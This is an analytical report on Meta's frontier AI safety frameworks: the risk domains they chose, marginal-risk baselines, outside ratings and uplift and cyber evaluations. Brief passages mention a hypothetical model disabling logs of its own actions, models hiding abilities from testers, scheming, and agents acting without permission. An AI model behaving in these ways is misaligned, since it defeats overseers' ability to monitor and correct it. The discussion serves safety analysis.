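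Meta's official statements to the US government focused on competition. When the NTIA asked which risks of publishing model weights were the most severe, Meta answered that the worst would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them. In March 2025, a month after the framework came out, Meta sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The document mostly argued for open models and did not contain the word "safety", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. When the government published its plan that July, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, praised it for creating jobs, strengthening the economy and protecting national security, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*.

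These statements were company positions, unlike LeCun's interviews. But Meta made them while lobbying, so they are better evidence of what it wanted from the government than of how it assessed any particular danger.

### Counting the benefits

In a section on assessing benefits, Meta argued that the reason to build advanced AI is its potential to help society. Measures that reduce risk can also reduce the benefits, so Meta said a company should consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release a model, and should look for safeguards that address significant risks without destroying the benefits.

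Meta did not explicitly use this argument to justify having only two domains, but it can easily be extended to do so. Every additional domain creates another chance of a false alarm, in which Meta withholds a safe model and people lose its benefits. If a test is unreliable, the losses from false alarms could outweigh the harm it prevents. This supports caution about adding any domain, but it does not favour the two Meta chose, since models with strong biological or cyber abilities can also speed up medical research or help defenders repair software.

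The framework does not explain how to weigh benefits against risks. Meta acknowledged that benefits are hard to quantify because they emerge gradually, many have no obvious measure (the value of a scientific advance, for example), and people disagree about how much an economic gain matters to society. It offered no scale or procedure for overcoming these problems, which leaves much to the judgement of the executives who approve a release.

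Meta also treats gradual harms and gradual benefits unequally. It wrote that risks, like benefits, emerge gradually, but one of its four criteria excludes a gradual harm unless its catastrophic effects cannot be remedied, while a gradual benefit can count in favour of a release. Meta kept the benefits section almost unchanged in 2026, but shortened "tremendous potential" to "potential".

### Why these two domains?

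Most of these arguments would support any short list. Meta needs the claims about urgency and testing to defend this particular one, because only those claims distinguish one domain from another.

The Frontier Model Forum partly supports both. It says that cyber threats and those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have historical precedents, whereas the risks from autonomous AI are entirely new and there is no established way to assess them. It adds that countries generally recognise the dangers that belong in these frameworks, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture. That could be a reason to leave out persuasion, since governments disagree about what counts as harmful influence.

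The Forum is not fully independent, because Meta is a member and the report surveys members' practices, but its list is still longer than Meta's. It found an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover autonomous behaviour as well as cyber risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it noted only that every member covered at least two of these three broad areas. Novelty might explain why Meta left out autonomy in 2025, but it cannot explain why Meta left out nuclear weapons. Meta's announcement said that prioritising its two areas would help protect national security while promoting innovation, but this does not explain the omission either, because nuclear weapons are also a national security risk.

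## The critics' case that the list was too short

Critics of the 2025 Framework could point out that Meta's closest rivals had set thresholds for risks that Meta left out. In early February 2025, OpenAI was using the December 2023 "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic was using version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework the day after Meta published its framework.

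| Risk | Meta | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under investigation, no threshold |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research automation | No | Yes, under "model autonomy" | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous or deceptive AI | No | Yes | Yes, provisionally | Checkpoint for more testing, no threshold |
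| Persuasion | No | Yes | No | No |

Like Meta, Anthropic had thresholds in only two areas, and cyberattack was not one of them. But Meta was the only one of the four companies with no threshold for AI research automation, and the only one to leave out nuclear weapons. Its omission of persuasion is weaker evidence for the critics, since only OpenAI covered it. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped both persuasion and nuclear weapons from the categories it tracked, which brought its list close to Meta's.

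Meta is unlikely to have overlooked these risks. The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* studied three companies' policies and gave autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples of abilities that had thresholds. A month later, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* named loss of control, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as a typical concern of such frameworks. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* compared twelve companies, and only G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a similarly narrow list, which covered biological threats and cyberattacks.

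Meta's best reply is that a longer list does not show that the extra thresholds work. Google later called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory" and set no acceptable level of risk for them, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The comparison therefore does not prove that Meta's list was wrong, but it does show that a company could publish a threshold and label it provisional, which Meta chose not to do.

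### What the outside raters found

Several organisations have graded Meta, and their headline scores say less about the length of the list than one might expect.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave Meta an F in its first index, scoring it 0.65 out of 4.3. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported the result in December 2024, before Meta had a framework. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), gave Meta a D+ (1.32), fourth of nine companies. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

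Meta's C- for safety frameworks is more relevant here than its overall grade, which also reflects matters such as child safety and the treatment of whistleblowers. Reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but complained that its framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months after Meta had added loss of control, so the addition evidently did not satisfy them.

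SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looks only at the published frameworks. It uses 65 criteria to compare them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company gets 0% on a criterion its framework does not mention and 100% for exemplary practice.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification*, a July 2025 score sheet that uses criteria from SaferAI's scheme, ranked Meta first of five companies on identifying risks. Meta scored 33%, mostly because it got 69% for modelling how harm could happen. But it got only 25% for covering the risks that experts commonly discuss, the same as Google DeepMind and half of what Anthropic and OpenAI each received. It got 0% for justifying its exclusions, and those three rivals did little better, with 10% each.

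Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, later applied the full set of criteria to twelve companies. Meta's 2025 Framework scored 21% overall, against a median of 18%, and ranked fourth behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI and G42. Meta again had the highest score for risk modelling. They listed the omission of loss-of-control risk among the Framework's weaknesses, and noted that Meta had published criteria for including risks without explaining why the excluded risks didn't meet them.

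The 21% score is weak evidence for either side. Risk identification counts for a quarter of the total, and the two criteria on covering known risks and justifying exclusions make up 40% of that quarter. They are worth ten points out of a hundred, so a company could do badly on both and still rank well. The scores also depend on who assigns them. Meta's text did not change between July 2025 and the later study, yet its score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23% on very similar criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

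AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since other raters also count things like safety research and published test results. Meta's framework therefore compared better with its rivals' than its wider safety record did.

### Making a test the price of entry

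Few critics object to starting from disasters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, which companies can find by studying past attacks such as the NotPetya malware. The problem is Meta's requirement that testers be able to simulate a route to the outcome. Under that rule a danger must be measurable to count, which favours dangers that people already know how to study. Security researchers had hacking puzzles and past attacks to work from, and biologists had laboratory protocols, but nobody had a past incident comparable to NotPetya for loss of control.

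Stelling and colleagues argue that waiting for good tests could be dangerous because AI abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, and some harms might be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from a first accident. A model might also hide its abilities from its testers. The requirement would then fail where it matters most, because a model that can deceive its testers is both more dangerous and harder to simulate.

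Meta argued that a rule capable of stopping development needs evidence. That is a good reason not to set a threshold for a risk, but a much weaker reason to say nothing about it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed cyber operations as a capability the company would investigate, without setting a threshold. In 2026 Meta created a similar category for outcomes that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. The state of testing in 2025 did not prevent Meta from creating that category then.

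Meta can fairly add that participants in its threat-modelling workshops could have proposed new domains. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its procedures for finding and adding new risks after a model's release, the highest score of the twelve. But any domain proposed at the workshops would still have had to meet the four criteria, including the one about simulation.

### Harm without an attacker

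The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, responded the week Meta published the framework. It welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release but objected that the framework dealt only with misuse. Experts were predicting that AI agents would be a major trend of 2025, so the group found it strange that Meta had not considered how agents could lead to catastrophe.

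The gap comes from the way Meta built its tests. Suppose Meta used a model to run experiments on its own computers, and the model began switching off the logs of its actions. Under the 2025 rules, testers would ask whether the model enabled a threat actor to carry out a scenario, or how much better people performed with it than without it. This case involves no threat actor and no people whose performance the testers could compare, so the model could pass every test Meta had described and still behave this way.

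Meta's cyber tests would pick up some of the danger from models acting on their own, which is the best defence of the short list. A model that can break into a well-protected network for a criminal could also do so with nobody directing it. But a model working inside a company may not need to break in, because it may already have access to the systems it could damage. Tests of ability also do not show what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute records an incident at Alibaba Cloud that involved "agentic behaviors without permission", which is a matter of behaviour as well as skill.

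This objection is largely right, and Meta's later promises support it. In 2026 the company made commitments that had no equivalent in the 2025 Framework. It promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down, and to test the models against that description. It also promised to report signs of scheming and to assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally.

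### A high bar for the risks on the list

The Center for AI Policy also thought the thresholds were too narrow within the two domains. Besides questioning the word "uniquely", it noted that Meta first tested whether a model had all the capabilities a scenario required. A model that helped with only one important step might therefore escape the safeguards.

The "high" risk level answers much of this objection. But Meta wrote only that closer evaluation "may include" uplift studies, and did not promise to run one whenever a model was strong on a single step.

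The rule on stopping development has another weakness. A model counts as critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Meta could therefore keep developing a model by proposing a narrower deployment, perhaps to a small number of staff, or safeguards so strict that the model was barely useful. This matters less for the listed risks, because keeping a model away from criminals makes misuse less likely. But it offers much less protection against the risks missing from the list. Restricting a model to Meta's own researchers would do little to stop it from acting on its own, and those researchers are the people who would use it to automate AI research.

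### Slow harm

Meta's fourth criterion requires a catastrophe to be either immediate or irremediable. Critics can object that some of the worst effects of AI may build up gradually. The Future of Life Institute mentions the concentration of power and the erosion of people's cognitive independence as harms that are hard to capture with existing measures.

The wording excludes less than this objection suggests. Concentration of power might count as irremediable, since the people who gained it could block attempts to take it back, though it would probably still fail the simulation requirement. The criterion rules out only harms that are both slow and fixable. Meta can reasonably reply that people have time to notice and respond to such harms, so a company need not halt a model in advance.

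The remaining objection is that Meta decides beforehand which harms are fixable. A remedy can exist but come too late, for instance because people disagree for years about whether AI is causing the damage. Meta did not explain how it would judge whether a harm is fixable, or who outside the company could challenge that judgement.

### What Meta kept private

Because Meta withheld the details of its scenarios, outsiders cannot check whether the tests match the dangers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still objecting to undisclosed thresholds in 2026.

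Security is a reasonable defence for leaving out specifics, because a detailed account of how to make a weapon could help someone make one. SaferAI's criteria allow companies to remove dangerous information. Meta could have said more, as xAI later did when it published five concrete steps in its account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. But Meta was more open than most about its risk models, and in July 2025 it scored 90% for using and publishing them, the highest of the five companies.

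The defence does not cover the risks that Meta left out. Stating that Meta had considered nuclear weapons, and which criterion they failed, would not have helped an attacker. The Canadian developer Cohere came close to this, explaining that it had left out nuclear risk and autonomous AI because research on them lacked mature methods and often lacked clear threat models. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere little credit for this, but readers could at least see the reason and dispute it.

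## Whether a model must be the only route to the harm

In the 2025 Framework, Meta uses the "net new" test to help decide which outcomes to list and the "uniquely enable" test to decide which models are critical. Both tests depend on what people could do without some piece of technology, so Meta has to assume what they would use instead.

The Center for AI Policy asked whether Meta's model would still "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model could also enable it, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon.

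A rival model can affect whether Meta's model counts as critical, because Meta's model is critical only if the scenario would not occur without it. Suppose Meta and a competitor each release a model on the same day, and either model could guide amateurs through making a weapon. If one model were unavailable, the amateurs could use the other, so neither is critical, even though the amateurs would fail if neither had been released.

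Human experts are less of a problem, because most of the chemical and biological scenarios specify who is acting. If a scenario concerns small cells with little skill, it doesn't matter that experts could cause the harm unaided, unless the cell can recruit one.

"Net new" is harder to interpret. It excludes outcomes that people can already bring about with "existing tools and resources", a phrase Meta did not define. But Meta's definition of an uplift study gives textbooks, the internet and existing AI models as examples of "existing resources". If the two phrases mean the same thing, an outcome could drop off the list because a competitor's model had made it achievable, even though the danger had grown. Meta said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, but it never said it would do so for this reason. The ambiguity probably did little to shorten the original list, since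 the outcomes on it were meant to be beyond what anyone could yet do, but it matters more as models improve.

The cyber scenarios use another baseline, the price of services on the black market, which can also change. If criminals use AI to sell hacking more cheaply, hacking with a new model has to cost even less to fit the scenario.

### The same model measured twice

The numbers in this example are invented. Groups of amateurs attempt a difficult step in making a weapon, and researchers record how often they succeed.

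| What the group can use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Books and the web | 2% |
| Books, the web and existing AI models | 9% |
| All of these and the new model | 10% |

If 1,000 groups tried, 100 would succeed with the new model, 90 with existing AI models, and 20 with books and the web but no AI. The new model's uplift is therefore 8 percentage points over books and the web, and 1 point over existing models. AI as a whole would add 80 successful groups, 10 of them because of the new model.

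Both figures are correct. The 8 points measure how much AI has increased the danger, while the 1 point measures how much danger Meta could avert by withholding this model, if people would otherwise use existing models. Neither figure includes the number of groups that try. A model that is cheaper or easier to run could lead more groups to try without changing the success rate.

On a literal reading, the new model does not uniquely enable the step under either baseline, because some groups succeed with books alone. Applying the test to probabilities would require a figure for how rare success must be before it counts as something that "would not occur", and Meta gave none.

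Now suppose the 10% came from four releases, perhaps by four different companies, and that every company treats an uplift of 5 points as significant.

| Release | Success rate | Uplift over the best earlier option | Uplift over books and the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 9% | 3 points | 7 points |
| Fourth | 10% | 1 point | 8 points |

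If each company compares its model with the best earlier one, no release is significant, even though the success rate has risen fivefold. Ten more releases that each added 4 points would raise the rate to 50%, and all ten would pass. If the companies instead compare their models with books and the web, the third release exceeds the threshold.

### The case for marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the extra risk that a release adds to what society already faces. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the main academic argument for using this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were concerned that people were blaming open-weight models for dangers that existed anyway. For example, a language model might give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but Wikipedia already does.

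They proposed that anyone assessing a misuse risk should

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
2. describe the existing risk without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They said this did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk.

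The method does not automatically clear a model. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable risk in creating sexual images of real people without their consent. Such judgements can also go out of date. Their conclusion about software flaws depended on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically, and by September 2026 OpenAI had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

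The NTIA adopted the same idea in its 2024 report to the US president on open-weight models. The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater for models with open weights than for closed ones;
- it is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI;
- future open models would add to the risk from those already released.

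The NTIA used existing models as the baseline in the last condition because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on unreleased models. The agency recommended that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions (NTIA fact sheet, 2024).

Meta had asked for this kind of analysis. In a passage the NTIA quotes, it wanted the government to compare open models with "preexisting technologies" and with closed models. Meta's Joelle Pineau was also one of the many co-authors of the Kapoor paper. In January 2025, just before Meta published its framework, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness.

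The strongest argument for the approach is that if people could do the same harm with something they already have, withholding a model protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. But this does not justify Meta's word "uniquely", which turns marginal risk, a matter of degree, into a yes-or-no test. If a new model raised the success rate in the example from 9% to 60%, its marginal risk would be very large, yet some groups would still succeed without it. Meta's "high" level would probably cover that model, but the critical level might not.

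### The objections, and some replies

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful. They object to making it the only comparison, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They warn that it could lead to exponential growth in risk, which would happen if each release could add a fixed percentage to the existing level. At 10% per release, risk would roughly double after seven releases. If each release instead added a fixed number of points, as in the example above, risk would grow steadily but still without limit.

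Their other objection is that some existing models may not stay available. A company can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards, but it cannot withdraw published weights. Suppose the 9% in the example came from a competitor's chatbot, and the competitor then strengthened its safeguards and the rate fell to 3%. If Meta had already published its model's weights because the uplift was only 1 point, amateurs could still use that model to succeed 10% of the time, and its uplift would now be 7 points.

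Raman and colleagues also argue that an unmitigated risk somewhere in the world does not justify adding a similar one. The NTIA had already explicitly rejected this most permissive use of marginal risk in its July 2024 report, which did the most to bring the concept into US policy. It warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that defences change between releases, and that their method includes existing defences and the ease of building new ones. If laboratories that make DNA to order start screening for dangerous sequences, the success rate might fall even as models improve. This is a good reason to keep measuring total risk, but it gives no assurance that defences will keep up. Kapoor and colleagues said that their method was not enough to decide on releases, because it does not weigh benefits against risks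 and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The expert consensus has since become more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still presents marginal risk as one possible approach, but warns that small increases in risk can compound even if each looks acceptable. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed as an open question how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

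A baseline can even remove a whole risk domain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) left loss of control off their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is defensible because the document supplements a broader framework that does cover loss of control. Meta similarly wrote in the 2026 version of its framework that loss of control may be about equally likely however a company deploys a model, but included it anyway. A company with only one framework would leave a serious gap if it omitted every danger that open and closed models share.

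### What Meta changed in 2026

The main test in Meta's 2026 Framework, "substantially contribute", requires a model to be a material factor in an outcome, but it need not be the only possible one. A getaway driver is a material factor in a robbery even if the gang could have hired someone else. The two models released on the same day in the earlier example could therefore both meet the new test. The Framework does not define "material" numerically. Raman and colleagues had suggested treating an increase in risk as substantial if it is more than merely detectable, but Meta did not adopt that or any other general rule.

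Meeting the "uniquely enable" standard is still one of two ways for a model to become critical. The standard is now defined only as "an essential controlling factor", and the definition no longer includes the statement that the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

Meta also reworded its definition of "net new". An outcome now counts as net new if people cannot bring it about with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". The availability of a competitor's chatbot therefore no longer rules an outcome out, though specialised software for designing biological molecules might, since it is not general-purpose AI. The change log lists the new main test but not this rewording, which arguably affects what the framework covers just as much.

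The cyber scenarios changed in the same direction. They now use the cost or time that would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" instead of black-market prices. The glossary defines "Frontier AI" as models that Meta itself is developing, so read literally, the change is narrower than it seems. Meta presumably meant advanced AI in general.

However, the definition of an uplift study did not change, and the control group still has access to existing AI models. In the invented example, the outcome would pass the "net new" test because hardly anyone succeeds without AI. But the uplift study would show a gain of only 1 point, so Meta might conclude that the model was not a material factor and could be deployed. An outcome can therefore be on the list because AI in general makes it possible, even if each new model is cleared because earlier models already made it possible.

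How often this would happen depends on how much weight Meta gives to uplift studies. Several of its other tests do not compare the model with existing AI. For instance, a model reaches the high level for corporate break-ins if it reliably completes a realistic attack on a network without triggering alarms. For chemical and biological risks, Meta compares results, where possible, with the performance it thinks would remove an attacker's bottleneck, such as a human expert's. These tests would catch some models that an uplift study might clear.

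Meta's control group is also unusual. Raman and colleagues write that studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet searches, and they cite Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 as an example.

### Easier to trigger, with milder consequences

While widening the test, Meta softened what happens when a model meets it.

| Level | Test in 2026 | Consequence in 2025 | Consequence in 2026 |
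|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Release | Deploy |

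The 2025 and 2026 frameworks differ less in substance than in their labels. In 2025 Meta could already resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate mitigations, and it planned to bring high-risk models down to moderate. The 2026 text still bars external deployment of a high-risk model until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and it now requires Meta to validate those safeguards. Meta also rates a model before applying safeguards, so a high rating doesn't necessarily rule out releasing the model with them in place.

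Meta did weaken some of its commitments. Under the earlier default, it would stop work on a critical model and limit access to a small number of experts. It now promises "heightened access controls" without saying how many people may have access. The conditions for continuing development are also inconsistent. The table in the 2026 Framework requires catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels", but the explanation below it is stricter and requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

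Pairing a broader test with milder consequences is reasonable. If a rule stops all work, a company has a strong incentive to interpret it narrowly, and the word "uniquely" made that easy. The new arrangement should bring more models under scrutiny, but its value depends on whether the safeguards work.

### What evidence would settle the choice of baseline

An uplift study could measure both baselines by comparing three groups: one with books and the web, one that also has existing AI models, and one that has the new model as well. Researchers would need to test the existing models with and without their safeguards, since attackers can remove safeguards more easily from an open model than from a closed one. Repeating the study with the same tasks for each generation of models would show whether small increases were adding up.

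Researchers would also need to know how attackers choose models. If criminals readily switch between them, existing models are a realistic baseline for the effect of one more release. If most use whatever is newest or easiest to obtain, a study that gives the control group a full set of older models will understate what a new one adds. Records of how often companies withdraw models or fix their safeguards would show how long existing alternatives last. Some of this evidence would come too late for the model in question, and the NTIA noted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a release.

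The baseline without AI is better for deciding which outcomes to cover, because a danger should not leave the list once AI has made it real. Both figures matter when deciding whether to release a particular model, and a company could limit total risk as well as the increase from each release. The decision is difficult when open models that nobody can recall have already pushed total risk past the limit. Withholding another equally capable model would then prevent little harm directly, and the main safety argument for withholding it would be that other developers might do the same.

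## Whether cyber and chemical-biological risk deserved priority

Critics of the 2025 Framework wanted Meta to keep its two risk domains and add others. Meta had called cyber and chemical-biological risks "the most urgent", yet its published 2024 studies of Llama 3 had found no significant uplift in either. Most of the evidence that these risks were urgent came later.

### The Llama 3 studies

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the cyber study, in which 62 Meta employees volunteered to attack simulated targets. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour attacking one target using a search engine but no AI model, then an hour attacking a different target of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each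 person completed.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

This was weak evidence of safety. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the novices may have improved through practice. But some volunteers were short of time then, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which could have hidden a real benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. A dramatic improvement was therefore unlikely, but a gain of 22% could have been real.

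The same team ran 85 simulated ransomware attacks in which Llama 3 acted without human help. The model was good at finding services running on the network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The team did not try the more elaborate prompting and agent software that a determined attacker might use.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the chemical and biological study. Teams of two each spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for an attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. Control teams had only the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3, which Meta had equipped with web search, software for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success.

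Llama 3 gave no significant uplift, whether Meta pooled the results or separated them by model size and type of weapon. Meta said a preliminary study had confirmed that its sample was large enough, but its account of the uplift study does not give the number of teams. The uplift study also tested only planning, and a team that writes a good plan may be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

Other researchers had similar results. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), every study that compared language models against internet access had found no significant increase in biological risk. In one, RAND used 45 participants to compare the attack plans of teams with and without a language model. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework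 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023 and the early studies had no well-defined criteria for what an uplift study should look like.

Meta therefore did not choose its two domains because it had measured a present danger in them, and it wrote that its outcomes did not reflect what its models could do. It had other reasonable grounds for including them. Wan and colleagues noted that the British and US governments had already raised concerns about AI and cyberattacks, and Meta had working tests in both domains. But since Meta included cyber and biological risk without measured uplift, a lack of measured uplift could not by itself justify leaving other risks out.

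### Chemical and biological tests in 2026

By April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* had rated the company's new Muse Spark model high risk for chemical and biological harm before safeguards, and moderate or lower after them. Meta gave the high rating because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model would do so.

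Some of the evidence came from tests of ordinary scientific skill. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, well above the expert baseline, while Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, scored 26.1%. Such skills are dual-use, so Meta also tested 44 tasks that it thought would stop an attacker who had no help. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on a scoring guide written by specialists. The table shows how many tasks reached that level.

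| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational, such as planning | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

(Meta's text gives Muse Spark's biological score as 53%, but its chart shows 8 of 16.)

These tests measure the danger more directly than general science questions do, but the scores are rough. Meta found that specialists could disagree about how to design the tasks, how to mark them and what score would show that a model could really help an attacker. It left "critical failures" (errors that might ruin an attempt) out of the published scores because the specialists disagreed about what counted as one. It also used the open-weight model in the table to mark every answer, including that model's own. The models had no internet access or other tools, so the scores may understate what a full product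 could do.

Meta tested Llama 3 and Muse Spark differently, so the results can't be compared directly. In 2024 it measured how much Llama 3 improved people's planning. In 2026 it scored Muse Spark's own answers, asked outside specialists to review some of them, and applied the broader "substantially contribute" test. The jump in the virology score is good evidence that models became more capable, but none of these tests measured how much more an amateur could achieve with a model's help.

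If the tests of open-weight models are sound, anyone could already download a model about as helpful as Muse Spark without its safeguards. That makes the danger more urgent, but it also lowers the risk that Muse Spark adds.

### Cyber tests and Irregular's assessment

Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower even before safeguards. The model did well on isolated tasks but struggled to combine them. On Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 65.4% on a single attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real open-source software, Muse Spark succeeded 43.5% of the time.

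The security company Irregular ran more realistic tests. Muse Spark solved 19 of the 27 single-skill challenges at least once in 20 attempts, but none of the ten full scenarios, in which an attacker must move through several connected machines. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* agreed with Meta that the model lacked the autonomous ability needed for the Framework's scenarios. It cautioned that the results did not measure how well the model would do in real attacks.

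Irregular's assessment is useful outside confirmation, although Irregular did the work in collaboration with Meta. Irregular also thought Muse Spark might give a skilled attacker targeted help with a single step. Under the 2026 Framework, testers may look at whether a model can automate any one step that currently holds attackers back. Muse Spark failed all ten full scenarios, but that does not show that it cannot automate such a step, and Meta wrote that reliable performance on individual phases might give attackers meaningful uplift.

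In June Meta released a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) kept the same ratings. Meta did not repeat the autonomous hacking tests, arguing that users of a chat product could not give the model the tools it would need.

Meta changed its cyber rating in July with Muse Spark 1.1, which outside developers could connect to their own tools. It said it could not rule out high cyber risk before safeguards. The chemical and biological rating stayed high, and Meta rated both domains moderate or lower with safeguards in place.

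| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| BioTIER | Refusal of dangerous biology requests | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Cybench, one attempt | Self-contained hacking puzzles | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench, within ten attempts | The same puzzles | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% |
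| CyScenarioBench | Full attack scenarios solved at least once in 20 attempts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Muse Spark 1.1 got much better at puzzles but only slightly better at complete attacks. It gained a first foothold in six of the ten scenarios, up from three, and got further into the network in four, up from none. When Meta asked it to write working exploits for 869 known flaws, it succeeded on only 5 within two hours. OpenAI reported 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same time, though the two companies used different set-ups. Anyone judging from Meta's models alone would therefore have underestimated how urgent cyber risk had become by mid-2026.

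### What the numerical triggers can show

Under the 2026 Framework, Meta screens models with simple challenges on network break-ins and software flaws, allowing ten attempts at each. If a model reaches 75% in even one category, Meta treats it as high risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

Allowing ten attempts makes the trigger more sensitive. If a model has probability *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, or about 75% when *p* = 13%. A model can therefore reach the trigger even if most of its attempts fail, which is sensible if attackers can try again.

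Muse Spark must have reached the trigger, because it solved 84.4% of the forensics challenges on a single attempt. Meta then based the moderate rating on the harder tests. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97% overall, so the trigger can no longer distinguish between strong models, and Meta now uses the challenges to decide whether to test further. In 2025 Meta gave solving complex, professional-level challenges as an example of an ability that a dangerous model would need, but the 2026 Framework lists Cybench as a possible source of "simple" challenges.

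The scores also depend on the test set-up. Meta let Muse Spark submit up to 100 answers per attempt, and found that allowing only one would have cut its single-attempt Cybench score by 5.6 percentage points. Meta also discounted some successes because the model had found published solutions online. A fixed threshold means little unless Meta keeps such conditions constant.

The next stage relies more on judgement, because the high rating for break-ins depends on whether a model "reliably" completes a realistic attack within ten attempts. Muse Spark 1.1 completed one scenario once in 20 attempts, so a random ten of those attempts would have a 50% chance of including the successful one. That is hardly reliable, so Meta was being cautious when it adopted the high rating, as it said.

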